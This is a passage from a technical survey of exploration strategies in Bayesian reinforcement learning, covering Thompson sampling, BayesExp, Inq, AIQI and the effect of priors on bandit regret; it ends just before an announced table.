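Whether a policy can meet the weak standard depends on the discount function. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that meets it. The agent has a list of all the environments in the class and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of exploration in which it picks its actions by coin flips for $\log t$ steps. With natural logarithms, the bursts take up about 100 of the first million steps on average,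 so they hardly reduce the agent's average reward.

The agent changes its model of the environment only finitely often, because the true environment is on the list and the agent never has to reject it. Suppose the agent lost value on a substantial fraction of all steps by following its final model. Infinitely many bursts would then start at such steps. The effective horizon is constant under geometric discounting, so the bursts eventually outlast it. Each burst then has the same small chance of matching the optimal policy for a whole horizon, so eventually one would, and the result would contradict the final model.

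This can take an extremely long time. Suppose that only one particular sequence of 22 actions exposes the error (22 steps carry 90 per cent of the weight when $\gamma = 0.9$). About one burst in 4.2 million begins with that sequence, and the agent has made only about $\ln t$ bursts by step $t$. The expected number of successes therefore reaches one only when $t$ has about 1.8 million digits.

As the horizon grows, the bursts of exploration must grow too. Leike explains that an asymptotically optimal agent needs to explore for an entire effective horizon infinitely often, because the environment may change after any earlier burst. Under the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, this requirement prevents any deterministic policy from meeting even the weak standard. Under the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows slowly enough that the agent can space out its bursts until they take up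 a vanishing share of its time. At step 1,000,000, for example, it has to look about 4,600 steps ahead to cover 90 per cent of the remaining weight.

No computable deterministic policy meets the weak standard in this class under any discount function. If a program can compute the policy, another program can run it and reward only the actions it does not take. The policy then earns nothing, while the best policy earns 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy that can use random numbers could succeed. But if a program can compute the policy's action probabilities, an environment with two actions can reward whichever action is less likely. The policy then earns at most about half of the attainable reward.

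Such an environment is roughly as complex as the policy it defeats, so Lattimore and Hutter consider it a problem mainly in an adversarial world. Leike also describes a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is limit computable, meaning a program can keep revising its guess at the agent's next action and eventually settle on the right one.

### How randomised policies escape the impossibility theorem

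The theorem about strong asymptotic optimality does not apply to policies that randomise. When $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps of "down" cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which is enough to unlock the hidden reward. Suppose an agent chooses "down" with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at each step $t$, independently of its earlier choices, until it finds that reward. This probability falls to 0.01 by step 1,000,000 and keeps falling toward zero. In the environment without a hidden reward, the agent's value therefore approaches the optimal 0.5.

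But a run of three "downs" begins at step $t$ with a probability of about $1/t$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many such runs. A reward can therefore no longer lie behind a run that the agent will never make. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) say the key advantage of randomised policies is that their exploration probability can go to zero while they still explore infinitely often.

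The agent also has to make a new decision at every step. If it committed to all three steps at once, its value at the start of each run would be about 0.36 instead of 0.5. This would happen infinitely often, so the agent would not be strongly asymptotically optimal.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a method that William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, and it achieves optimal regret there. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to any countable class of environments. Their agent repeats two steps:

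1. It draws an environment $\rho$ from the class, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
2. It follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $\varepsilon_t$ slowly decreases to zero.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, a period that begins at step 10,000 lasts 88 steps. The agent keeps the same sampled environment for that long because some rewards come only after many steps in the same direction. If it sampled a new one at every step, an environment with a posterior weight of 0.01 would have a one-in-a-million chance of determining the next three actions.

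In the earlier example, arm A always gives a reward of 0.5 and arm B is unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent that assigns a 5 per cent chance to B always giving a reward of 1 never tries B when $\gamma = 0.9$. A Thompson sampling agent with the same prior has a 5 per cent chance of drawing the good version of B in each period. Pulling A does not change this probability, so the agent first tries B in the 20th period on average. If B turns out to be bad, the agent may waste the rest of that period on it, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent that tried B would return to A after one pull.

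The agent draws the true environment $\mu$ infinitely often, because the posterior weight of $\mu$ does not go to zero. In $\mu$, the expected next value of $1/w(\mu \mid h)$ equals its current value, and a non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1. It is also unlikely to grow much, so if $\mu$ starts with a weight of 0.1, the chance that its weight ever falls below 0.001 is at most 1 per cent. As long as the weight stays above 0.001, each of the infinitely many draws has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking $\mu$.

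These draws correct errors that a Bayes-optimal agent can keep forever. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, the actual rewards are lower than predicted and the environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may fit everything the agent sees while following its policy. But when the agent draws $\mu$ and follows the truly optimal policy, the rewards are higher than the other environment predicted, so that environment loses weight too. Leike offers this as an intuition for the result. The full proof measures how far the environments' predictions differ, because in stochastic environments a single period of low rewards may be bad luck.

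Leike and colleagues prove that, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\pi$ is the Thompson sampling policy and the expectation is over the histories it produces in $\mu$. This is asymptotic optimality in mean. Equivalently, the probability that the gap exceeds any fixed size goes to zero. The theorem places no condition on how fast the horizon grows, so it holds even for the weights $1/(t(t+1))$. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes and the discount function meets some mild conditions, regret grows more slowly than time.

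Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike's counterexample has a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a path that gives no reward along the way. In some environments in the class, the path leads to a reward of 1 from some step $k$ on. Suppose the path never leads to a reward in the true environment. Checking it at step 1,000 rules out only the environments where the reward has become available by then, so the agent has to keep checking.

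The agent checks the path less and less often. Suppose the environment where the path never opens has prior weight 1/2, and the one where it opens at step $k$ has prior weight $1/(2k(k+1))$. After an unsuccessful check at step 1,000, the environments where it opens later have a combined posterior weight of about 0.1 per cent, so each draw starts another check with at most that probability. But once the agent has taken the first step along the path, it is committed to the second, even though turning back would be better. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often.

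Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike leaves open whether it is. Convergence in mean implies that the time-averaged gap goes to zero in expectation. Weak asymptotic optimality also requires this average to go to zero with probability 1 along the agent's actual history.

### BayesExp: exploring while there is enough to learn

A different approach is to measure how much the agent would learn. Its information gain from new data $h'$ after a history $h$ is

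$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)},$$

which is large if the data change the posterior weights a lot. In the example with A and B, pulling A gives no information. Pulling B reveals its type, so the expected gain is 0.29 bits if B has a 5 per cent chance of being good and 0.08 bits if it has a 1 per cent chance. An information-seeking agent, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2013, always chooses the policy with the highest expected gain. It ignores pure noise, because a fair coin's results are unpredictable but do not help distinguish between environments.

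BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. If the most informative plan available has an expected information gain above a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows that plan for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again. Because the threshold decreases to zero, an agent that gives B any positive chance of being good eventually tries it.

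The agent can go through these phases without losing too much reward if its prior has finite entropy. The entropy, $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2(1/w(\nu))$, measures in bits how uncertain the agent is at the start. Averaged over the prior, the total information the agent gains can't exceed this entropy. A prior over an infinite class can still have finite entropy. For example, the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have an entropy of 2 bits.

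Every exploration phase before step $t$ has an expected gain above $\varepsilon_t$, so the average number of phases under the prior is at most the entropy divided by $\varepsilon_t$. With an entropy of 10 bits, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$, there are on average at most about 316 phases in the first million steps. Each lasts at most 33 steps, so together they take up about 1 per cent of the time at most. In an environment with a prior weight of 0.1, the expected number of phases is at most ten times the average under the prior.

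This calculation explains the condition in Lattimore's theorem, which Leike reports. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of stochastic environments if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$, so that the share of time spent exploring shrinks to zero. A threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that meets this condition exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than $t$. But BayesExp is deterministic, so it cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

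### Inq: expeditions without commitment

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), that does reach the strong standard in this class, including environments with chance. Like BayesExp, Inq looks for plans with high expected information gain, which they call expeditions, but it never commits to finishing one.

At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, including those it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

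$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain of the expedition}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term in the braces keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It also makes long expeditions rare. For a three-step expedition it equals 1/36, so choosing that expedition three times in a row has a probability of at most about 1 in 47,000. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that was locked into long expeditions would see its value "plummet infinitely often".

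The proof assumes a prior with finite entropy. The usual universal prior has infinite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use the weights $2^{-(1+\delta)K(\nu)}$ for some $\delta > 0$, scaled to add up to 1. With $\delta = 0.1$, ten extra bits of program length reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 2,048 instead of 1,024.

The expected information gain of every expedition goes to zero because finite entropy limits the total information Inq can gain. If some expeditions of a fixed length kept offering more than a fixed amount of information, Inq would always have at least some fixed chance of completing one, so it would complete infinitely many and gain infinite information. As the expected gain goes to zero, so does the probability of exploring. Inq then has little left to learn about any course of action, including those it does not take, so its Bayes-optimal action is also nearly optimal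 in the true environment.

The theorem assumes a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting. Inq learns to predict the results of any plan over 100 steps, and eventually over 1,000, but if its horizon kept growing, its predictions might never become accurate over the full horizon.

### AIQI: a fixed rate of random actions

AIXI, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all use models of the environment. In February 2026, Kim and Lee introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which has no such model and predicts only its own returns. The return from a step is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. At each step, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to forecast the return for each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest forecast, but with a fixed probability $\tau$ it chooses an action uniformly at random.

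If a return covers the next 66 steps, the agent can calculate it only after those steps have passed. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in turn. With 104 predictors, for example, each one forecasts the return at every 104th step, so the agent already knows all the earlier returns that predictor needs as data.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can be strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The exploration rate $\tau$ must be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$, and the returns must cover a long enough horizon in fine enough steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can meet these conditions by acting at random in one step in a thousand, rounding returns down to multiples of 0.001 and using the 66-step returns and 104 predictors from the example. The result extends to discount functions that decrease faster than a geometric one, but not to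 those with a growing horizon.

The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture must give positive weight to the predictor that forecasts AIQI's returns correctly. This is a stronger condition than including the true environment in a class, because AIQI's returns depend on its policy, and its policy depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions.

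A fixed exploration rate works because the minimum probability of any action sequence of a given length does not shrink over time. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, each action has a probability of at least 0.0005 at every step. AIQI's forecasts become accurate on the histories it is likely to produce. For a plan of $L$ steps that it would not normally follow, the forecasting error can be larger by a factor of up to $2000^L$. This factor stays constant over time, so the error on such plans also goes to zero. In the example above, the proof uses plans of up to 39 steps, for which the factor is about $10^{129}$, so the proof gives no reason to expect fast learning.

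If the exploration rate fell as $1/t$, the factor would grow without limit and could grow faster than the forecasts improve. Suppose again that a reward appears only after three "downs" in a row, and that the agent chooses "down" only when it acts at random. At a fixed rate of 0.001, such a run begins about once in 8 billion steps, so it will eventually happen. At a rate of $1/t$, the agent still acts at random infinitely often, but three random "downs" in a row become so rare that they may never happen. If no such run has started before step 100, the chance that one ever will is about 1 in 160,000. Lattimore and Hutter's agent can use the probability $1/t$ because each of its random decisions starts a burst of exploration.

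Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI on a rock-paper-scissors game, a simplified form of poker and a small grid world. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better than Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI, because it does not search through possible futures. With far more computing time, the approximation of AIXI can reach optimal performance. The experiments do not test the theorem directly, because Kim and Lee used fewer predictors than the proof requires and started with heavy exploration, which they then reduced to a rate of 0.01.

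### Optimal in every environment, therefore optimal in the mixture

Kim and Lee prove a lemma that connects these guarantees to Bayes-optimality. If a policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in every environment of a class, it is also asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in any mixture $\xi$ of that class. With probability 1, the gap $V_\xi^* - V_\xi^\pi$ on the policy's own histories ends up no larger than $\varepsilon$.

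For any history $h$, let $G_\nu(h)$ be the gap between the best attainable value in $\nu$ and the value of $\pi$ there, and let $G_\xi(h)$ be the same gap in the mixture. The proof starts from the inequality

$$G_\xi(h) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,G_\nu(h).$$

It holds because the Bayes-optimal policy does no better in any environment than that environment's best policy. With probability 1, the posterior weights converge, and in each environment that keeps a positive weight, the gap is eventually at most $\varepsilon$. Finitely many of these environments carry nearly all of the remaining weight. If they carry 99 per cent, the others add at most about 0.01 to the sum, and the same argument works for 99.9 per cent or any higher share short of 100.

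Similarly, Thompson sampling is asymptotically Bayes-optimal in mean. Under the mixture, the expected value of the right-hand side is the prior-weighted average of the expected gaps in the separate environments. Each expected gap goes to zero, so their average does too.

The converse of the lemma is false. AIXI has a gap of zero in its mixture at every step, but like every deterministic policy, it is not strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in all computable environments for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. Similarly, the agent that gives B a 5 per cent chance of being good and always pulls A is Bayes-optimal, so the left side of the inequality is zero. On the right side, the environment with a good B contributes $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. No policy can remove this loss without testing B, and the agent expects the test to lose more reward than it gains.

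The lemma compares policies on the histories that the exploring agent produces. If a Bayes-optimal agent inherited Inq's history after a long time, it could hardly improve on Inq's policy, even as judged by its own prior. The lasting difference between the two agents is therefore the reward Inq gave up to obtain that history. In the example with A and B, testing B once lowers the initial value under the prior from 0.5 to 0.4775, but if B is good, the agent receives a reward of 1 instead of 0.5 at every step.

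AIQI may do badly when it takes over from another agent and learns from that agent's history. Suppose an episode pays 1 at the end if the agent chooses action 1 at every step, nothing if it starts with action 1 but later deviates, and 0.3 if it starts with any other action. If the earlier agent completed only 15 per cent of the episodes it began with action 1, AIQI estimates a return of 0.15 from starting with action 1 and 0.3 from starting with anything else, so it avoids action 1. Kim and Lee use an environment of this kind to prove that AIQI is not self-optimizing. A Bayes-optimal agent given the rules would immediately start choosing action 1 at every step.

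### What the exploring agents spend, and where the prior remains

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Where the prior still enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Only when it expects the information to pay | Highest value in the mixture, but not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments | Determines which actions the agent ever tests |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Random bursts, starting with probability 1/t | Weak, for deterministic environments and geometric discounting | The order of the list determines which model the agent acts on |
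| Thompson sampling | Follows a randomly drawn environment for one horizon | In mean, for any discount function | Determines how often the agent draws each environment |
| BayesExp | Seeks information while the expected gain exceeds a threshold | Weak, if the horizon grows more slowly than time | Determines what counts as informative |
| Inq | Takes single steps of informative expeditions at random | Strong, for bounded horizons | Must have finite entropy, and sets the chance of each expedition |
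| AIQI | Random actions at a fixed rate | Strong up to ε, for bounded horizons, with a grain of truth | Weights the return predictors and affects how fast they learn |

An agent can lose a lot of reward by exploring. Leike gives an example in which a safe arm gives a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of $n$ other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose that $n = 100$, the safe arm gives 0.995 and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that considers the 100 possibilities equally likely does best by staying with the safe arm, which has a value of 0.995. Thompson sampling never draws an environment where the safe arm is best, so it starts with one of the others. If it keeps to its first draw for a period of 459 steps, its initial value is at most 0.02 on average.

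A designer can also choose a prior with which Thompson sampling loses little value at the start. Leike notes that some classes, including the one AIXI uses, contain their own mixture $\xi$ as an environment. If $\xi$ has a weight of 0.99 and the other environments share the rest in their original proportions, the overall mixture is still $\xi$. The weight of $\xi$ therefore never changes, and the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99 per cent of its periods. If the first period covers 99 per cent of the discount weight, the agent's initial value in the mixture is within 0.02 of the highest possible.

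The agent is still asymptotically optimal in mean, but it takes longer to correct its prior. If we make the same change in the example where B has a 5 per cent chance of being good, the agent draws the good version of B with probability 0.05 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, it first tries B in the 2,000th period on average, after roughly 200,000 steps.

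## How much the prior matters in bandits and Markov decision processes

A Thompson sampling agent in a general environment eventually corrects a bad prior, but the theorem that guarantees this gives no rate. In bandits and small Markov decision processes, researchers can calculate or measure how much reward the agent loses before that happens. The loss ranges from almost nothing to a fixed amount at nearly every step, and two priors meant to express ignorance can lead to very different losses.

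### Regret on average and regret in one problem

Studies of bandits usually add up regret over $T$ steps without discounting. If $q^*$ is the expected reward of the best arm and $q_{a_t}$ that of the arm the agent pulls at step $t$, the regret in a fixed problem $\theta$ is

$$R_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(q^* - q_{a_t}\right)\right].$$

Bayes regret is the average of fixed-problem regret over the prior, $\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,R_T(\theta)$. Minimizing it is the undiscounted version of Bayes-optimality. Fixed-problem regret, like asymptotic optimality, is defined for each environment separately.

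Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that arm 1 is better than arm 2 by 0.1, and gives 1 per cent probability to arm 2 being better by the same amount. If it pulls arm 1 for 10,000 steps, its Bayes regret is only 10, but its regret if arm 2 is better is 1,000. In general, the regret in a problem $\theta$ can be as large as the Bayes regret divided by the prior probability $w(\theta)$. An agent with low Bayes regret can therefore still have high regret in problems that are unlikely under the prior. Liu and Li (2015) point out in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that an analysis of Bayes regret essentially assumes that the prior is correct.

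Fixed-problem regret has a lower bound that does not depend on any prior. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved it in 1985 for arms with one unknown parameter, and Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis extended it in 1996. It applies to every policy whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ in every problem of the class. For arms with normally distributed rewards, such a policy satisfies

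$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{D_i}, \qquad D_i = \tfrac12 \ln\left(1 + \frac{\Delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which arm $i$ falls short of the best arm and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The number $D_i$ measures how much evidence one pull gives against the possibility that arm $i$ is really the best. With one inferior arm and $\Delta = \sigma = 1$, the bound is about $2.9 \ln T$, which comes to 40 for a million steps.

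The bound does not cover an agent that always pulls arm 1, because that agent's regret grows linearly when another arm is better. It also does not cover a Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed discount factor, because such an agent can permanently abandon the best arm.

### Four uninformative priors for Gaussian arms

For arms that give a reward of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling meets the bound with either of two common uninformative priors. But for normally distributed rewards with unknown means and variances, Honda and Takemura (2013) found in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* that whether it meets the bound depends on the prior.

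They compared two uniform priors, the reference prior and the Jeffreys prior, which are all flat in the mean but treat the standard deviation $\sigma$ differently. Statisticians design the reference prior to let the data influence the posterior as much as possible. The Jeffreys prior comes from a formula that gives the same result however the parameters are written. None of these priors has a finite integral, so the agent must first pull each arm a few times to get a proper posterior.

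Thompson sampling meets the logarithmic bound with the uniform priors. With the reference prior, its expected regret grows at least as fast as $\ln T$, and in some problems the factor multiplying $\ln T$ is larger than the one in the bound. With the Jeffreys prior, its expected regret grows at least as fast as some positive power of $T$.

An unlucky start shows why. Suppose arm 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent already knows that arm 2 has a mean of 0. The agent uses the Jeffreys prior and first pulls arm 1 twice, getting −0.495 and −0.505. Because these rewards are so close together, it concludes that arm 1's variance is probably tiny and its mean very near −0.5. At each later step, it draws a mean for arm 1 from its posterior and pulls arm 1 only if the draw is above 0, which has a probability of about 1 in 40,000. Pulling arm 2 gives it no information about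 arm 1, so it spends about 40,000 steps on the wrong arm on average, losing 1 per step in expected reward.

The two rewards average less than 0 and lie within 0.01 of each other in only about one run in 2,300. If they are ten times closer together, the average wait rises to 4 million steps. Such a start is ten times rarer but adds a hundred times as much regret, so the rarer the start, the more it contributes to the expected regret. Only the horizon limits the wait, and the expected regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

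With the other priors, the agent begins with more pulls, and all of them have to agree closely to mislead it:

| Prior | Density in σ | First pulls | If the rewards are ten times closer together, the start is rarer by a factor of | and the wait is longer by a factor of | Meets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1/σ² | 2 | 10 | 100 | No, polynomial regret |
| Reference | 1/σ | 3 | 100 | 100 | No, factor too large |
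| Uniform in σ | constant | 4 | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Uniform in σ² | σ | 5 | 10,000 | 100 | Yes |

The uniform priors also help by giving more weight to large variances, so the agent is slower to conclude that a few low rewards reveal an arm's true mean. The extra pulls alone don't explain the difference. If the agent with the Jeffreys prior also started with four pulls, a start with rewards ten times closer together would be 1,000 times rarer, but the wait would be 10,000 times longer.

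Honda and Takemura stress that their result concerns expected regret. The average is poor because a few runs have enormous losses, while Thompson sampling with these priors performs well in all the others. A designer who will run the agent once may reasonably accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of a long failure, but doing so gives up the guarantee of logarithmic regret.

They also call the reference and Jeffreys priors "too optimistic" and the uniform ones "conservative". An "optimistic" prior in this sense makes the agent too confident in its early estimates, so it explores too little, whereas optimistic agents explore more because they act on the most promising hypothesis.

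### Why "uniform" is no safe default, and a repair

Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama (2023) show in *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* that whether a uniform prior meets the bound depends on which parameters it is uniform in. For Gaussian arms, a prior that is uniform in the mean and $\sigma$ meets it. A prior that is uniform in the mean and $1/\sigma$ has density $1/\sigma^2$ in terms of $\sigma$, so it is the Jeffreys prior and fails. For Pareto distributions, which have heavy tails, a uniform prior fails even with the usual choice of parameters.

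Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for arms whose rewards are uniformly distributed between unknown limits. They proposed a change to the sampling step that lets a designer keep the reference or Jeffreys prior. For Gaussian arms, the agent calculates the sum of squared deviations of an arm's rewards from their average, replaces it with 1 if it is below 1, and then draws from the resulting distribution as before.

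In the unlucky start above, the sum is 0.00005. Replacing it with 1 raises the probability of drawing a mean above 0 from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 5, so the agent soon pulls arm 1 again. As the agent collects more rewards, the sum normally exceeds 1, and the replacement then has no effect. Lee and colleagues prove that this truncation makes Thompson sampling meet the bound with both the reference prior and the Jeffreys prior. Strictly speaking, the agent is no longer Bayesian, because it draws from a distribution other than its posterior.

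One simulation used six arms with uniformly distributed rewards and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. Ordinary Thompson sampling did best with the prior that is uniform in the mean and $\sigma$, and had large regret with the reference and Jeffreys priors. Truncation considerably improved the results for the reference prior.

The repair adds an assumption about the scale of rewards, because the number 1 depends on their units. If an arm's standard deviation is 0.01, the sum of squares takes about 10,000 pulls to reach 1, and until then the agent treats the arm as far noisier than it is. Lee and colleagues prove a regret bound with a corresponding $1/\sigma^2$ term for each inferior arm. This term does not grow with $T$, so it does not affect the asymptotic comparison, but it could account for most of the regret in a short run.

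### How regret depends on the weight of the truth

The Gaussian results compare priors that all spread their weight widely. Liu and Li asked how Thompson sampling's fixed-problem regret depends on the weight $w$ that the prior gives to the truth. They analysed a case with two arms and two hypotheses, where the worst regret is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{w}} \;\text{ for small } w, \qquad \sqrt{(1-w)\,T} \;\text{ for } w \text{ close to } 1.$$

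The upper and lower bounds depend on $T$ and $w$ in the same way. The upper bounds require that no single reward can change the agent's beliefs too much.

In their hard example for small $w$, arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ under both hypotheses. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2 + \Delta$ under the true hypothesis and $1/2 - \Delta$ under the false one. Telling the hypotheses apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of arm 1. Thompson sampling initially pulls arm 1 about once every $1/w$ steps, so it needs about $1/(w\Delta^2)$ steps, and its regret grows by about $\Delta$ on nearly every step. The regret is largest when $\Delta$ is just small enough for this to take the entire horizon $T$, which gives $\Delta \approx 1/\sqrt{wT}$ and a regret of about $\sqrt{T/w}$.

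If the prior probability of the true model falls by a factor of 100, the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling rises by a factor of 10. In Solomonoff prediction, the same change would add fewer than seven errors to the bound. The predictor receives informative data at every step, while the Thompson sampler receives them only when it pulls an arm that is unlikely to be the best under its posterior.

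*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) shows that the minimum exploration a confidently wrong prior forces on an agent grows only with the logarithm of the prior's confidence. Suppose there are ten options, and the prior gives 99 per cent to a wrong one and divides the rest equally. The odds against the right option are 891 to 1, with a logarithm of 6.8. At 99.99 per cent, the logarithm is 11.4. These logarithms measure how much evidence the agent needs to change its mind. The logarithmic growth is compatible with Liu and Li's much steeper dependence because a Thompson sampler with such a prior collects that evidence slowly.

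A good prior can help just as tangibly. In a drug-dosing problem from the same paper, the agent starts from a model of how the body clears the drug, adjusted with one blood sample. Thompson sampling with this prior lowers cumulative regret by a factor of 1.8 compared with either standard dosing or Thompson sampling without the prior. But if the model doesn't account for deficiency in the enzyme DPD, the prior will give high probability to wrong predictions for patients with that deficiency.

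Liu and Li's bounds assume no connection between the hypotheses, but most practical models have one. If an arm's true success rate is 0.6, a uniform prior gives that exact value zero weight, yet Thompson sampling still does well because rates close to 0.6 lead to almost the same predictions and actions. It can therefore be sufficient for the prior to put enough weight near the truth. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) states a requirement of this kind, called "prior thickness". Liu and Li note that without a connection between the hypotheses, Thompson sampling over an uncountable class has linear regret in the worst case for most of them.

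When the true environment is outside the agent's model class, the outcome can also depend on chance. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling behaves in two-armed bandits when its models are wrong. In the case the paper calls self-confirming, the agent's beliefs end up entirely on one of two models, with a positive probability of each. Regret persists whenever the data move the agent's beliefs towards a model that recommends the worse arm.

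### Prior data that rank the arms wrongly

Designers often replace a hand-written prior with data from an earlier, similar problem. In *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a farmer who chooses between fertilisers using yields from another plot. They study an optimistic agent that is given a bound $L$ on how far an arm's old and new mean rewards may differ. For each arm, the agent calculates the highest mean reward that is plausible given the old data, the new data and $L$. It then pulls the arm with the highest value.

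In their experiment, the four arms had mean rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35, the tolerance was 0.05, and the agent started with 500 old rewards for each arm. They varied the best arm's mean in the old data and ran the agent for 100,000 steps, averaging 100 runs:

| Best arm's mean in the old data | The same plus the tolerance | Regret from the second-best arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63, above the true 0.6 | Logarithmic, below that of an agent without old data |
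| 0.49 | 0.54, between the two best arms | Logarithmic, still below that of an agent without old data |
| 0.40 | 0.45, below the second-best arm's 0.5 | Linear |

In the last case, the old data keep the agent's estimate for the best arm too low, so it pulls the second-best arm on almost every step. It loses 0.1 each time, or nearly 10,000 over the run. The agent learns from the new rewards that the second-best arm is worth 0.5, and it has no reason to question that value.

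Prevost and colleagues note that if the amount of old data stays fixed while $T$ grows, the agent eventually returns to the usual logarithmic rate. But the agent's plausible range widens only with the logarithm of time, so the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of misleading rewards. The asymptotic guarantee therefore offers little protection against a large, misleading data set.

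The damage also depends on how the old data were collected. It was much smaller when an earlier bandit algorithm had collected them over 2,000 steps. The arm that is best in the new problem had looked poor in the old one, so the algorithm rarely pulled it and recorded only a few misleading rewards for it.

The choice of agent depends on how much the designer is willing to weaken its guarantee. Prevost and colleagues prove that no algorithm can benefit from old data and keep its guarantee in every problem unless it has a bound on how much the old and new arms differ.

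### When exploration buys nothing

All these failures come from exploring too little, but exploration can also be wasteful, at least as measured by Bayes regret. Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits*, calculated how much it adds to regret in one model. At each step, the agent chooses among a few randomly generated options, each described by $d$ numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen option's numbers plus noise, and the agent has to learn the $d$ weights, which are drawn from a Gaussian prior.

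Because every step brings new random options, the agent learns about equally fast whatever it chooses. Singhvi and colleagues prove that when the number of steps grows in proportion to $d$, all policies reduce the average uncertainty at the same rate to first order. A greedy agent, which always takes the option with the highest expected reward, therefore has the lowest possible Bayes regret in the limit.

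Thompson sampling has the same information as the greedy agent but adds a random error to every decision. If the noise has the same variance as the prior weights and the agent has taken as many steps as there are dimensions, the greedy agent's regret per step is 38 per cent of random selection's, and Thompson sampling's is 62 per cent. After ten times as many steps, Thompson sampling's regret per step is 1.95 times the greedy agent's, and the ratio approaches two over long horizons.

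This result depends on the random options and on a prior that is correct and equally uncertain in all directions. Singhvi and colleagues caution that the result does not show Thompson sampling to be inferior in general and gives no guarantee for each fixed set of weights. In the earlier bandits with permanent arms, a greedy agent could keep choosing a poor arm and never get the information that it gets here at every step.

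A large supply of good arms can also reduce the need to explore. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, simulated arms that pay 0 or 1, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. They gave the agent a separate prior for each arm, with as much weight as four observations. An accurate prior was centred on the arm's true success rate, while a noisy prior's centre was off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

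They compared Thompson sampling with a nearly greedy agent that usually picks one of the arms with the highest posterior means. The table also includes a similar agent that ignores the prior and has to try every arm once. It shows the average regret after 50,000 steps:

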